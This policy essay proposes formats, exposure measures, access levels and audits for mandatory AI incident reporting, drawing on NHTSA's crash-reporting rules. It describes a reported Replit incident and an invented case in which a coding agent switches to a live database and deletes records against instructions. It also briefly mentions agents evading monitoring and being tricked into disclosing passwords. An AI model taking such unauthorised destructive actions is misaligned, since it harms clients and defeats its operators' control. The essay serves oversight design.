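In *AI Incidents*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2025) propose mandatory reporting of near misses. They define a near miss as an event in which harm nearly occurred but chance or an intervention prevented it, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction. They would leave hazards, unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to an event, to voluntary reporting.

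Near misses can show which safeguards work. If an agent asks for permission to delete a live database and an employee refuses, the record shows that the approval step prevented a loss. But a popular agent might make thousands of requests a day that people refuse for ordinary reasons. One workable rule would require a report only if the action would have caused reportable harm.

Records should also distinguish real harm from a researcher's proof that harm is possible. In Kumar and colleagues' catalogue, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involved real harm. Only five of the 285 records from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations did, compared with 179 of the other 202. The 38% therefore mostly reflects how much security researchers publish, and is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are.

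Each record should include how the incident came to light. Without that field, an analyst could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how autonomy relates to harm. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records were disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When the researchers adjusted the full catalogue to give every level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the share of records with real harm ranged only from 34% to 45%. Some groups were tiny, so this doesn't show that autonomy makes no difference.

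Companies also need more than one way to find out about failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that relied only on its monitors could have missed many of these. Like NHTSA's form, an AI incident record should list every source that alerted the company, not only the first. Analysts could then use the overlap between monitors and complaints to estimate how many incidents both missed. *FLARE-AI* (2026) checks whether existing report forms record how an incident was discovered, among other details.

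### Measuring exposure

Even perfect incident records can't show how often a system fails, so companies should also file regular reports on how much people use their systems. These should be separate from the incident records, because a company with no incidents still has usage to report. They also need planning, since Lin and colleagues warn that exposure data may be impossible to recover if nobody collects them from the start.

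The best unit depends on the system.

| System | Main unit | Second unit | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Conversations | People using it each month | A conversation can last one question or several hours |
| Agent | Tasks started | Risky actions, such as deletions and payments | A company can split one job into many tasks |
| Embedded system, such as diagnostic software or a robot | Cases assessed or hours of operation | Cases or hours in difficult conditions | Some hours contain far more opportunities to fail |

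For chatbots, conversations are a good unit for single dangerous answers. For harms that develop over weeks, such as emotional dependence, it is better to count people, because one person may have hundreds of conversations. Developers can easily count tokens, but a long answer isn't necessarily riskier than a short one.

For agents, the choice of unit can reverse a comparison of incident rates. Suppose version A of an agent wrongly deletes data 20 times in 2 million tasks, and version B does so 10 times in 500,000 tasks. That is 10 deletions per million tasks for A and 20 for B, so B looks worse. But if each version had permission to delete data in only 200,000 of its tasks, the rate per million such tasks is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A looks worse. Exposure reports should therefore give task totals by version and by type of permission, using the same categories as the incident records.

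Monthly exposure totals would suit products that change often. The developer of a hosted model can count customers' calls but may not know what tasks they are for, while the deployer does. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may not know the number of calls either, so only deployers could report exposure.

Comparing two systems requires more than exposure data. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states what must match before anyone uses operational data to compare systems. It covers the capability in question, the measure of exposure, the deployment conditions, how companies record events, and who has access to the data.

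### What published proposals include

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes an international format. It keeps 29 of 88 possible criteria drawn from four existing frameworks. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and the system's name and version are optional. This suits a format that anyone can use, since a member of the public may not know the version. A regulator can demand more from companies, which the framework allows.

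Dixon and Frase wrote their list for a mandatory scheme. CSET describes it as "intentionally high level", so regulators would have to turn it into questions. It covers existing safeguards, and whether people can recover from the harm, more fully than the OECD's format does. For technical details, it relies on documents that developers write about their models, systems and training data. Those documents describe a system in general and may not show which tools a particular customer had connected on the day of an incident.

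Sidhu and colleagues compare these two proposals with the European Commission's templates, then offer their own. In their template, the regulator issues a number that links a company's initial, follow-up and final reports. The company must give the model's name and version, and it marks dates and some figures as known, estimated or unknown.

| Feature | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
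| Incident identifier | None | None | Links one reporter's successive reports |
| Model version | Optional | Through technical documents | Mandatory |
| Tools and permissions | Level of autonomy, optional | Existing safeguards and technical documents | Autonomy and connected tools, optional |
| Near misses | Within the broader category of hazards | A separate type of event | An open question |
| How someone detected the incident | None | None | Date of detection only |
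| Confidence in facts | None | None | For dates and some figures |
| Corrections | None | None | Follow-up and final reports |
| Exposure | Four broad levels of deployment | None | None |

The proposals agree most about harm. Dixon and Frase adopt the OECD's categories, such as physical, psychological and financial harm, and Sidhu and colleagues use similar ones. All three proposals also cover who was affected and what may have contributed.

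The biggest omission is exposure, meaning how much the system was used. The OECD's four levels run from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries, which is too vague to calculate a rate from. CSET's list has an element called "exposed population size", but that means the number of people harmed, not the number who used the system. None of the three explains how a developer and a deployer reporting the same incident would come to use the same number.

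### A worked example

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The following incident is invented but similar.

A software company runs a booking service for clinics, using an agent built on another company's model. On 9 March 2027 an employee asks the agent to remove duplicate entries from a test copy of one clinic's records. The test copy is unavailable, so the agent connects to the live database and deletes 41,200 records. The clinic complains the next morning. The software company, which is the deployer, asks the model's developer for help on 14 March, and both companies report the incident.

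Under a poor format, they might file these reports:

| | Developer's report | Deployer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Report number | D-118 | P-4402 |
| Date | March 2027 | 10 March 2027 |
| System | Assistant 4 | AI agent |
| What happened | Customer set up the agent incorrectly | AI malfunctioned |
| Harm | None known | Data loss |
| Cause | User error | Model error |

An analyst would probably count two incidents with different causes. Neither report gives the release, the agent's permissions or the size of the loss. A usable record combines what the two companies know:

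| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Incident identifier | 2027-00351, covering reports D-118 and P-4402 | Known |
| Dates | Began 9 March, 16:40. Deployer learned of it on 10 March and cut off the agent's access at 09:05. Developer learned of it on 14 March | Known |
| Versions | Model 4.2.1, booking product 7.3 | Known |
| Configuration and tools | Agent had passwords for the test and live databases and could delete records without approval | Known |
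| Conditions of use | Routine removal of duplicates, an intended use | Known |
| Failure type | Agent switched to the live database and deleted records | Known |
| Suspected cause | Developer blames the deployer for supplying the live password. Deployer blames the model for ignoring the instruction to use the test copy | Disputed |
| Harm | Clinic lost 41,200 records, of which 2,300 are still missing | First figure known, second estimated |
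| Detection | Clinic's complaint. No automated alert | Known |
| Correction history | On 20 March the deployer cut its estimate of missing records from 5,000 to 2,300, after finding a second backup | Known |

The companies still disagree about the cause, and both may be right. But an analyst can now search for other incidents in which agents could delete live data without approval. If the analyst also finds a near miss at another business, where the same model tried to delete live data and an employee refused permission, that would suggest an approval step could have protected the clinic.

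With exposure reports, the analyst can also compare releases. Suppose version 4.2.1 has had five such deletions in 1.2 million tasks with permission to delete, and version 4.2.0 had two in 2 million. The newer release has about four times the rate. If the two were equally reliable, the newer one would still account for at least five of the seven deletions about 7% of the time. The regulator therefore has reason to question the developer, but can't conclude that the update caused the problem.

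### How much work it would take

The best cost comparison is NHTSA's estimate for the crash reports. The agency estimates that they take two hours each and 19,208 hours a year in total, down from 31,319 hours under the earlier rules. It puts the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or $253 per report.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group that includes carmakers and suppliers, argues that NHTSA's estimate is far too low, because companies must check whether each crash they hear about is reportable. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices of deaths, injuries and property damage a year under a separate scheme. Not all of them involved cars with driver assistance, but the Order also defines notice more broadly than that scheme does. The group expects the work to grow as more cars have these systems, and rejects NHTSA's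 view that experience makes reporting more efficient. NHTSA replied that many reports are straightforward, and kept its estimate.

The group is right that filed reports don't account for the whole cost. If checking each of those 18,000 notices took an hour, the total would nearly double to about 37,200 hours, or $4.7 million at NHTSA's hourly rate, which is still small for an industry of this size. But a shorter form would save little of the checking time, because that time depends on which incidents are reportable, not on how many fields the form has.

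An AI incident record would probably take longer to complete than a crash report. At six hours each, 1,000 records would take 6,000 hours, less than a third of NHTSA's total. Software could fill in the version, tools and times from logs. The developer could supply the technical details, so a small business using its model wouldn't have to. If reports of the same incident shared an identifier, a second company would need to add only new information.

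Exposure reports would be extra work, but they would address one of the trade group's own complaints, that the crash data are of limited use partly because they don't account for the number of vehicles or miles driven.

### Early mistakes and outdated categories

A company that must name a cause within days may guess wrong or blame someone else, and its first answer may shape every later analysis. Sidhu and colleagues partly address this by asking reporters to describe what the system did without explaining why. Suspected causes go in a separate section, and a full analysis can wait for a later report. The European Commission also leaves the definitive cause to the final report, whereas the OECD and CSET formats include detailed causal categories from the start.

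Some classifications will remain uncertain even after an investigation, and analysts can calculate how much this affects their results only if the record shows which labels are in doubt. Kumar and colleagues flag 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent acted, was the target of an attack, or only produced output that a person acted on. By their original labels, 33% of the records in which the agent acted involved real harm. Reclassifying the debatable records to make this share as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27% to 42%.

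Categories can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on technology from before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Even in Kumar and colleagues' new catalogue, 113 records list "other" as the way the incident began. But frequent changes to the categories make trends harder to track, as NHTSA's new reporting triggers did in June 2025.

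A regulator can reduce both problems by storing the facts of each incident separately from its category labels. The record keeps the description, versions and tools as the company reported them, and gives the date of the category list used for each label. When the list changes, analysts can use the descriptions to relabel old incidents. The regulator could also label a few months of reports under both the old and new lists to show how much of any apparent trend comes from the new categories.

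## Who should get access, and who should check the reports?

A detailed incident record may include a patient's name, a trade secret or the method an AI agent used to get around its monitoring. Under the Order, everyone outside NHTSA gets the same redacted form, whether they work for a rival carmaker, a university or the state that maintains the road. A new mandate could add an intermediate level of access for researchers who accept legal limits on how they use the data. These researchers could then look for faults using sensitive details that the regulator withholds from the public.

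### Three levels of access

One workable design sorts the contents of a record by how much harm their publication could do.

| | Public table | Research file | Evidence file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | Anyone | Approved researchers and state agencies | The regulator and investigators it appoints |
| Event | Company, month, city, type of failure, harm, how the company found out | Exact date, time and place | Names of the people involved |
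| System | Product, release, whether the use was an intended one | Full configuration, tools and permissions | Internal design documents |
| Account | Narrative with narrow redactions | Full narrative and every correction | Video, logs and transcripts |
| Exposure | Monthly totals for each release | Totals by place and type of task | Raw usage records |

Researchers would work in a secure setting, running their analyses on the regulator's computers and taking away results but not records.

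The research file would meet most of a request the Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) made when NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the Order. Virginia wants unredacted reports of crashes on its own roads, under restrictions like those that protect its licensing and crash records. Without the exact date and place, it can't compare a company's reports with police records to find errors or missing crashes. It also points out that many menu entries read "other (see narrative)", so hiding the narrative can remove the details for several fields at once. NHTSA replied that it can't give confidential information to states, so a middle level would need explicit permission in law. That law would also have to override state public-records rules, or anyone might be able to request the same file from Virginia.

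The mandate should assign each field to an access level, so that officials decide only unusual cases. A panel outside the regulator's enforcement office could judge researchers' applications. It would ask whether the question concerns safety, whether the data could answer it, and whether the applicant has a conflict of interest. Because the records would never leave the regulator's computers, journalists not affiliated with a research organisation could also apply, unlike in the EU's scheme for platform data.

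A company could object to the release of a particular field if it offered a substitute that researchers could use to answer the same question. Either side could appeal against the panel's decision to an official who took no part in it, and then to a court. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already gives companies written reasons when it rejects a secrecy claim about a chemical, and they can appeal to a federal district court. Researchers should have the same rights when a regulator refuses them access.

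Approved researchers should be free to publish any finding, including the name of the company and the release at fault. The regulator would check their results for personal data, unfixed security weaknesses and confidential text, within a fixed period such as ten working days. The regulator couldn't block a conclusion, and the company would have no veto like the one OpenAI had over non-public information in METR's report. The law would have to state that a safety finding about a named release isn't a business secret, because Tesla argued in court that such findings were part of the harm it feared.

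### The opposite choice in Washington, D.C.

In the District of Columbia, the section of the code on testing permits, D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Program*, forbids the responsible department to disclose any record from a testing company to a third party, even in response to a public-records request. It makes exceptions for subpoenas, government investigations and certain periodic reports. According to the council's online copy, the section includes temporary amendments due to expire in January 2025, but the copy does not mark which parts they are.

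The periodic reports required by D.C. Council's *Data and crash reporting* give the public information that NHTSA doesn't. They must state how many miles a company's test vehicles drove, how many crashes they had while driving themselves, and what the company changed afterwards. A newer text in Counsel Stack's *Data and crash reporting* (2026) requires these reports every quarter instead of twice a year. Companies must also report each crash within 12 hours and send a fuller account within five business days, with the date, place, weather and a short description. The duty to publish doesn't cover those accounts.

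An outsider in the District can therefore estimate a company's crash rate but can't see whether its crashes resemble one another. NHTSA's file lets an outsider compare crashes but not estimate the rate. The District rate needs care, because the mileage includes miles that a human drove, while the crash count excludes crashes that happened when a human was driving. The District's rules cover test programmes, and a bill to allow driverless taxis failed in committee on 12 November 2026, according to *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026).

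### Confidentiality rules to settle in advance

Declaring fields public before companies file avoids most disputes. The Order does this for all but three fields, and the ODD field is the easiest of the three to make public. The Texas Department of Transportation (2026) suggested that NHTSA reconsider whether companies may keep it confidential when a vehicle was outside its ODD. AAMVA, which represents state licensing agencies, asked for a new field showing whether the system was within its ODD in *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026). The form already has this field, but companies can ask to keep the answer confidential. In the Washington Post's case, NHTSA couldn't show that publishing Tesla's answers would cause foreseeable harm.

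Narratives need a different rule, because some do contain secrets. Consumer Reports (2026) accepts protection for genuine trade secrets but wants a "heavy presumption of transparency" for the details of a crash on a public road. The insurers' research institute, the IIHS, asked NHTSA to ban redacting entire narratives. It also asked why the agency hides road names that its other crash databases include.

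At present a company can withhold its whole narrative by putting it in brackets, and can justify many such confidentiality claims in a single letter. A stricter form would require a reason for each bracketed passage, such as "design detail" or "unfixed weakness", and the published report would show that reason in place of the text. If the surrounding sentence made clear that the missing words gave the colour of a traffic light, readers could see that the company had called it a design detail.

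Chemical regulation uses deadlines and expiry dates to limit secrecy, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has struggled to keep up. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA has 90 days to rule on secrecy claims for the names of chemicals already on the market and on a representative sample of at least 25% of most other claims, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Updates TSCA CBI Review Statistics* (2021). Denison notes in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency* that the agency published its first decisions three and a half years after Congress required the reviews. EPA has since listed 17,364 cases as still under review.

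A deadline works only if the agency has few enough claims to decide. Tesla made about 3,100 claims in 2025, three for nearly every one of its 1,043 crashes. Reviewing a quarter of them would take 15 decisions a week for Tesla alone. If the law made the ODD field public and moved exact versions to the research file, only the claims about narratives would remain, and reviewing a quarter of those would take five decisions a week.

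Secrecy claims about chemicals also expire, most of them after ten years, according to EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026). EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. To extend the claim for up to ten more years, the company must justify the extension at least 30 days before the expiry date. If it doesn't, EPA may publish the information without further notice. The first claims were due to expire in June 2026, so it is too early to know how many companies will let them lapse. EPA (2026) published a list of these claims in April 2026 and updates it every month.

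Ten years is too long to keep software incident reports confidential. A limit of two or three years would still protect a release while rivals could learn most from it, and would let researchers study the reports while people still remember the product. Confidentiality should not expire automatically for personal data or for weaknesses that attackers could still use.

### Would coded version labels stay secret?

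A regulator could also publish a code instead of each release's name. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* describes a similar practice, in which the agency gives a unique identifier to each chemical whose name it has agreed to keep secret. If every crash with release 4.2.1 carried the code K7, an analyst could test whether K7 had an unusual share of crashes in poor visibility without knowing which release it was.

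The weakness is that software release dates are public. Suppose a carmaker announces six releases in a year, one every two months. With no other information, someone could match six codes to six releases in 720 ways. But the public table gives the month of each crash. If K7 first appears in March and K2 in May, they are probably the March and May releases, and the remaining codes can be matched in the same way. Old releases stay on some cars, but a sudden rise in reports with a new code would still show when the release came out.

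The regulator could publish only the half-year of each crash. Three codes would belong to each half, leaving 36 possible ways to match codes to releases. If a lawsuit named the release in one identifiable crash, readers could link that release to its code in every other record, which would cut the 36 to 12. Vaguer dates would also stop analysts from checking whether a release had more crashes in fog only because people used it in winter.

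Codes used in place of company names would be even easier to trace back. Tesla files so many of the Level 2 reports that anyone could identify its code by counting the rows for each code.

Coded labels would therefore hide names from casual readers but not from a competitor with a reason to work them out. They might protect names for longer when a developer updates a hosted AI model without announcing it. A regulator should publish them only where it could tolerate the names becoming public, and otherwise keep version data in the research file. EPA's list of expiring claims is a better use of codes. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims* explains that the list gives case numbers instead of companies' names. Outsiders have no public calendar to match those numbers against.

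### What NHTSA could improve now

NHTSA promised to consider better ways of presenting the data but gave no details or date. A good test, from the IIHS's comment, is whether a researcher can download the latest file, run a program and get usable results. The IIHS says this is currently impossible. In its study, it excluded 25% of the unique records because the event wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be less severe than the crashes people usually report to the police.

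Several of the institute's suggestions need no new law and no extra work from companies. NHTSA could publish one up-to-date row for each crash, with identifiers that are never missing and don't change between releases of the file. It could also publish a running count of redactions by company and field, with the number of confidentiality claims it has examined, so that readers could tell redactions it has approved from those it hasn't examined.

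Other suggestions would change what companies write. The institute wants NHTSA to tell companies that "minor damage" is too vague, since it seemed to mean a scratched bumper in some narratives and something like a broken rear windscreen in others. It also wants a field for the level of automation in use immediately before impact, which would remove much of the doubt the 30-second window creates about who was driving.

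### Checks, from cheap to expensive

Wider access helps outsiders find errors, but they can't check a report against evidence that only the company holds. So a mandate needs its own checks, and the ones that take the least work can cover every report.

| Check | What it involves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Software flags entries that contradict one another | A false account that is consistent |
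| Signed statement | An executive certifies that the reports are complete and true | Events the company never detected |
| Retention of evidence | The company keeps logs and video for a fixed period | Everything, unless someone examines them |
| Whistleblower channel | Employees can contact the regulator directly | Problems that staff don't know about or fear to report |
| Random audit | The regulator compares a sample of events with the logs | Rare omissions and events outside the logs |
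| Independent investigation | Outside experts examine one incident in depth | All the other incidents |

NHTSA's reporting website already restricts some entries based on what the company has entered elsewhere, according to the instructions in NHTSA's Order. It could also flag a notice date earlier than the crash, or a stopped car with a speed of 40 mph. Flagging such entries is safer than rejecting them, because an employee who can't submit a form may change a true entry to get the form accepted.

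The Order requires a company to submit a certificate if it wants to hide part of a report, but the filing instructions don't require it to certify that the report is true. A quarterly statement from a named executive that the reports are true would take little effort and give that person a reason to ask questions about them. A short rule can also preserve evidence, like the D.C. Council's requirement that test vehicles capture and store sensor data from the period before a crash. A stronger rule would specify how long to keep the data and also cover events that the company decided not to report. Keeping the data for two years would be enough for delays like those in Tesla's late reports.

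Whistleblowers can reveal what no automatic test would detect. More than 100 Cruise employees, for example, knew what the company's false report had left out. Independent investigators can also tell a company about its own crashes. Consumer Reports describes how Ford learned of a fatal Philadelphia crash involving its BlueCruise driver assistance when NTSB investigators contacted it a month later. Investigations like the NTSB's are practical only for deaths, suspected false reports and incidents that could point to a much larger danger.

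### What an audit of 100 unreported events can show

An auditor looking for omissions has to examine events the company did not report. Carmakers should already have a list to start from, since the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains about how many crashes they have to review. The auditor should sample the crashes that carmakers rejected as not reportable.

Suppose a company files 500 reports in a year and rejects 10,000 other events as not reportable. The regulator picks 100 of the 10,000 at random, checks the logs and finds none that the company should have reported. If a share *p* of the rejected events were reportable, the chance of finding none in 100 would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. At *p* = 2.95%, that chance is 5%. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the rejected events were reportable.

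Even three per cent of 10,000 is about 300 events, so the company might have omitted more than a third of the events it should have reported.

| Reportable events found in the sample of 100 | Upper limit for all rejected events | Most the company may have omitted | Highest omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 295 | 37% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 466 | 48% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 616 | 55% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 1,023 | 67% |

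The omission rate in the last column is the number of omitted events divided by the number of all reportable events. In the top row, that is 295 out of 795. These rates are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. To show that the company omitted no more than 5%, the regulator would have to check roughly 1,100 rejected events and find no omissions.

The regulator would need fewer checks if it targeted the sample. If 1,000 of the rejected events involved an airbag signal or an injury claim, it could draw all 100 from that group. If it found no omissions, the upper bound for that group would be about 30. The regulator should also check some of the other 9,000 events at random, because the targeted sample would not measure omissions among them.

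If each event took ten hours, an audit of 100 events would take 1,000 hours. The regulator could do that for a few large companies each year, or after a warning sign such as a batch of late reports. It must choose the sample itself. It should also compare the company's list with complaints and police records, because an audit of the list can't find a crash that isn't on it.

### Objections to wider access

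**Companies may look less hard for incidents.** A company that detects more incidents has more to report and explain. Ford had telemetry programmes for evaluating its own systems, but according to the NTSB report that Consumer Reports quotes, it had not designed them to send crash data or to support reporting under the Order. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post. Consumer Reports proposes that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles be required to identify and report incidents. NHTSA kept its broad definition of "notice", but that doesn't help when a company has arranged to receive no information.

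The proposal would need limits, since almost any connected product could send its maker more data, including private data about its users. A narrower rule could list the signals a company must collect, such as airbag deployments in cars or unauthorised deletions by an AI agent. Companies would also risk less by looking for omissions if penalties were lower for those they find and correct themselves.

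**Details may help attackers.** This objection is stronger for AI than for cars. If a record quotes the message that made an agent hand over its passwords, other people can reuse that message. The public table could include only the fact that a deceptive message led the agent to disclose passwords, with the wording added once the developer had fixed the weakness. Some weaknesses can't be fixed everywhere, because people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running the old version. The regulator should keep the methods for exploiting those weaknesses in the evidence file and give each method a code. Analysts could then see that five incidents involved the same method without learning how it worked.

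**Reports may identify people.** The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) has warned that recommendations in a global regulation on automated driving could put individual privacy at risk. Electrek matched reports to fatal crashes even though the day and street were hidden, but police and local press had already described those crashes. A minor injury may have had no publicity, and a neighbour or employer could identify the injured person from an exact time and place. Those details belong in the research file. Chatbot conversations are even more sensitive because they can identify a person even with the name removed, so researchers should normally see only extracts that the regulator has checked.

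**Rankings may mislead.** The Alliance for Automotive Innovation is right that current crash data can't support valid comparisons. But it asks NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, and neither change would supply the context those comparisons need. The shorter window would also exclude crashes in which the driver took control ten seconds before impact.

The Virginia Department of Transportation would instead add the missing exposure data by requiring monthly mileage from commercial ADS operators, which already track their fleets, but not for privately owned cars. Secrecy wouldn't prevent bad rankings, since people already compare raw counts. The regulator could publish its own comparison with uncertainty ranges and leave out any company whose detection methods differed too much from the others'.

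The manufacturers also want a single national data collection and a ban on separate state and local reporting. Virginia agrees that consistent federal data would be most efficient, but warns that states may build their own systems if the federal one shrinks. A ban on state reporting would be easier to defend if the states could read the federal reports in full.
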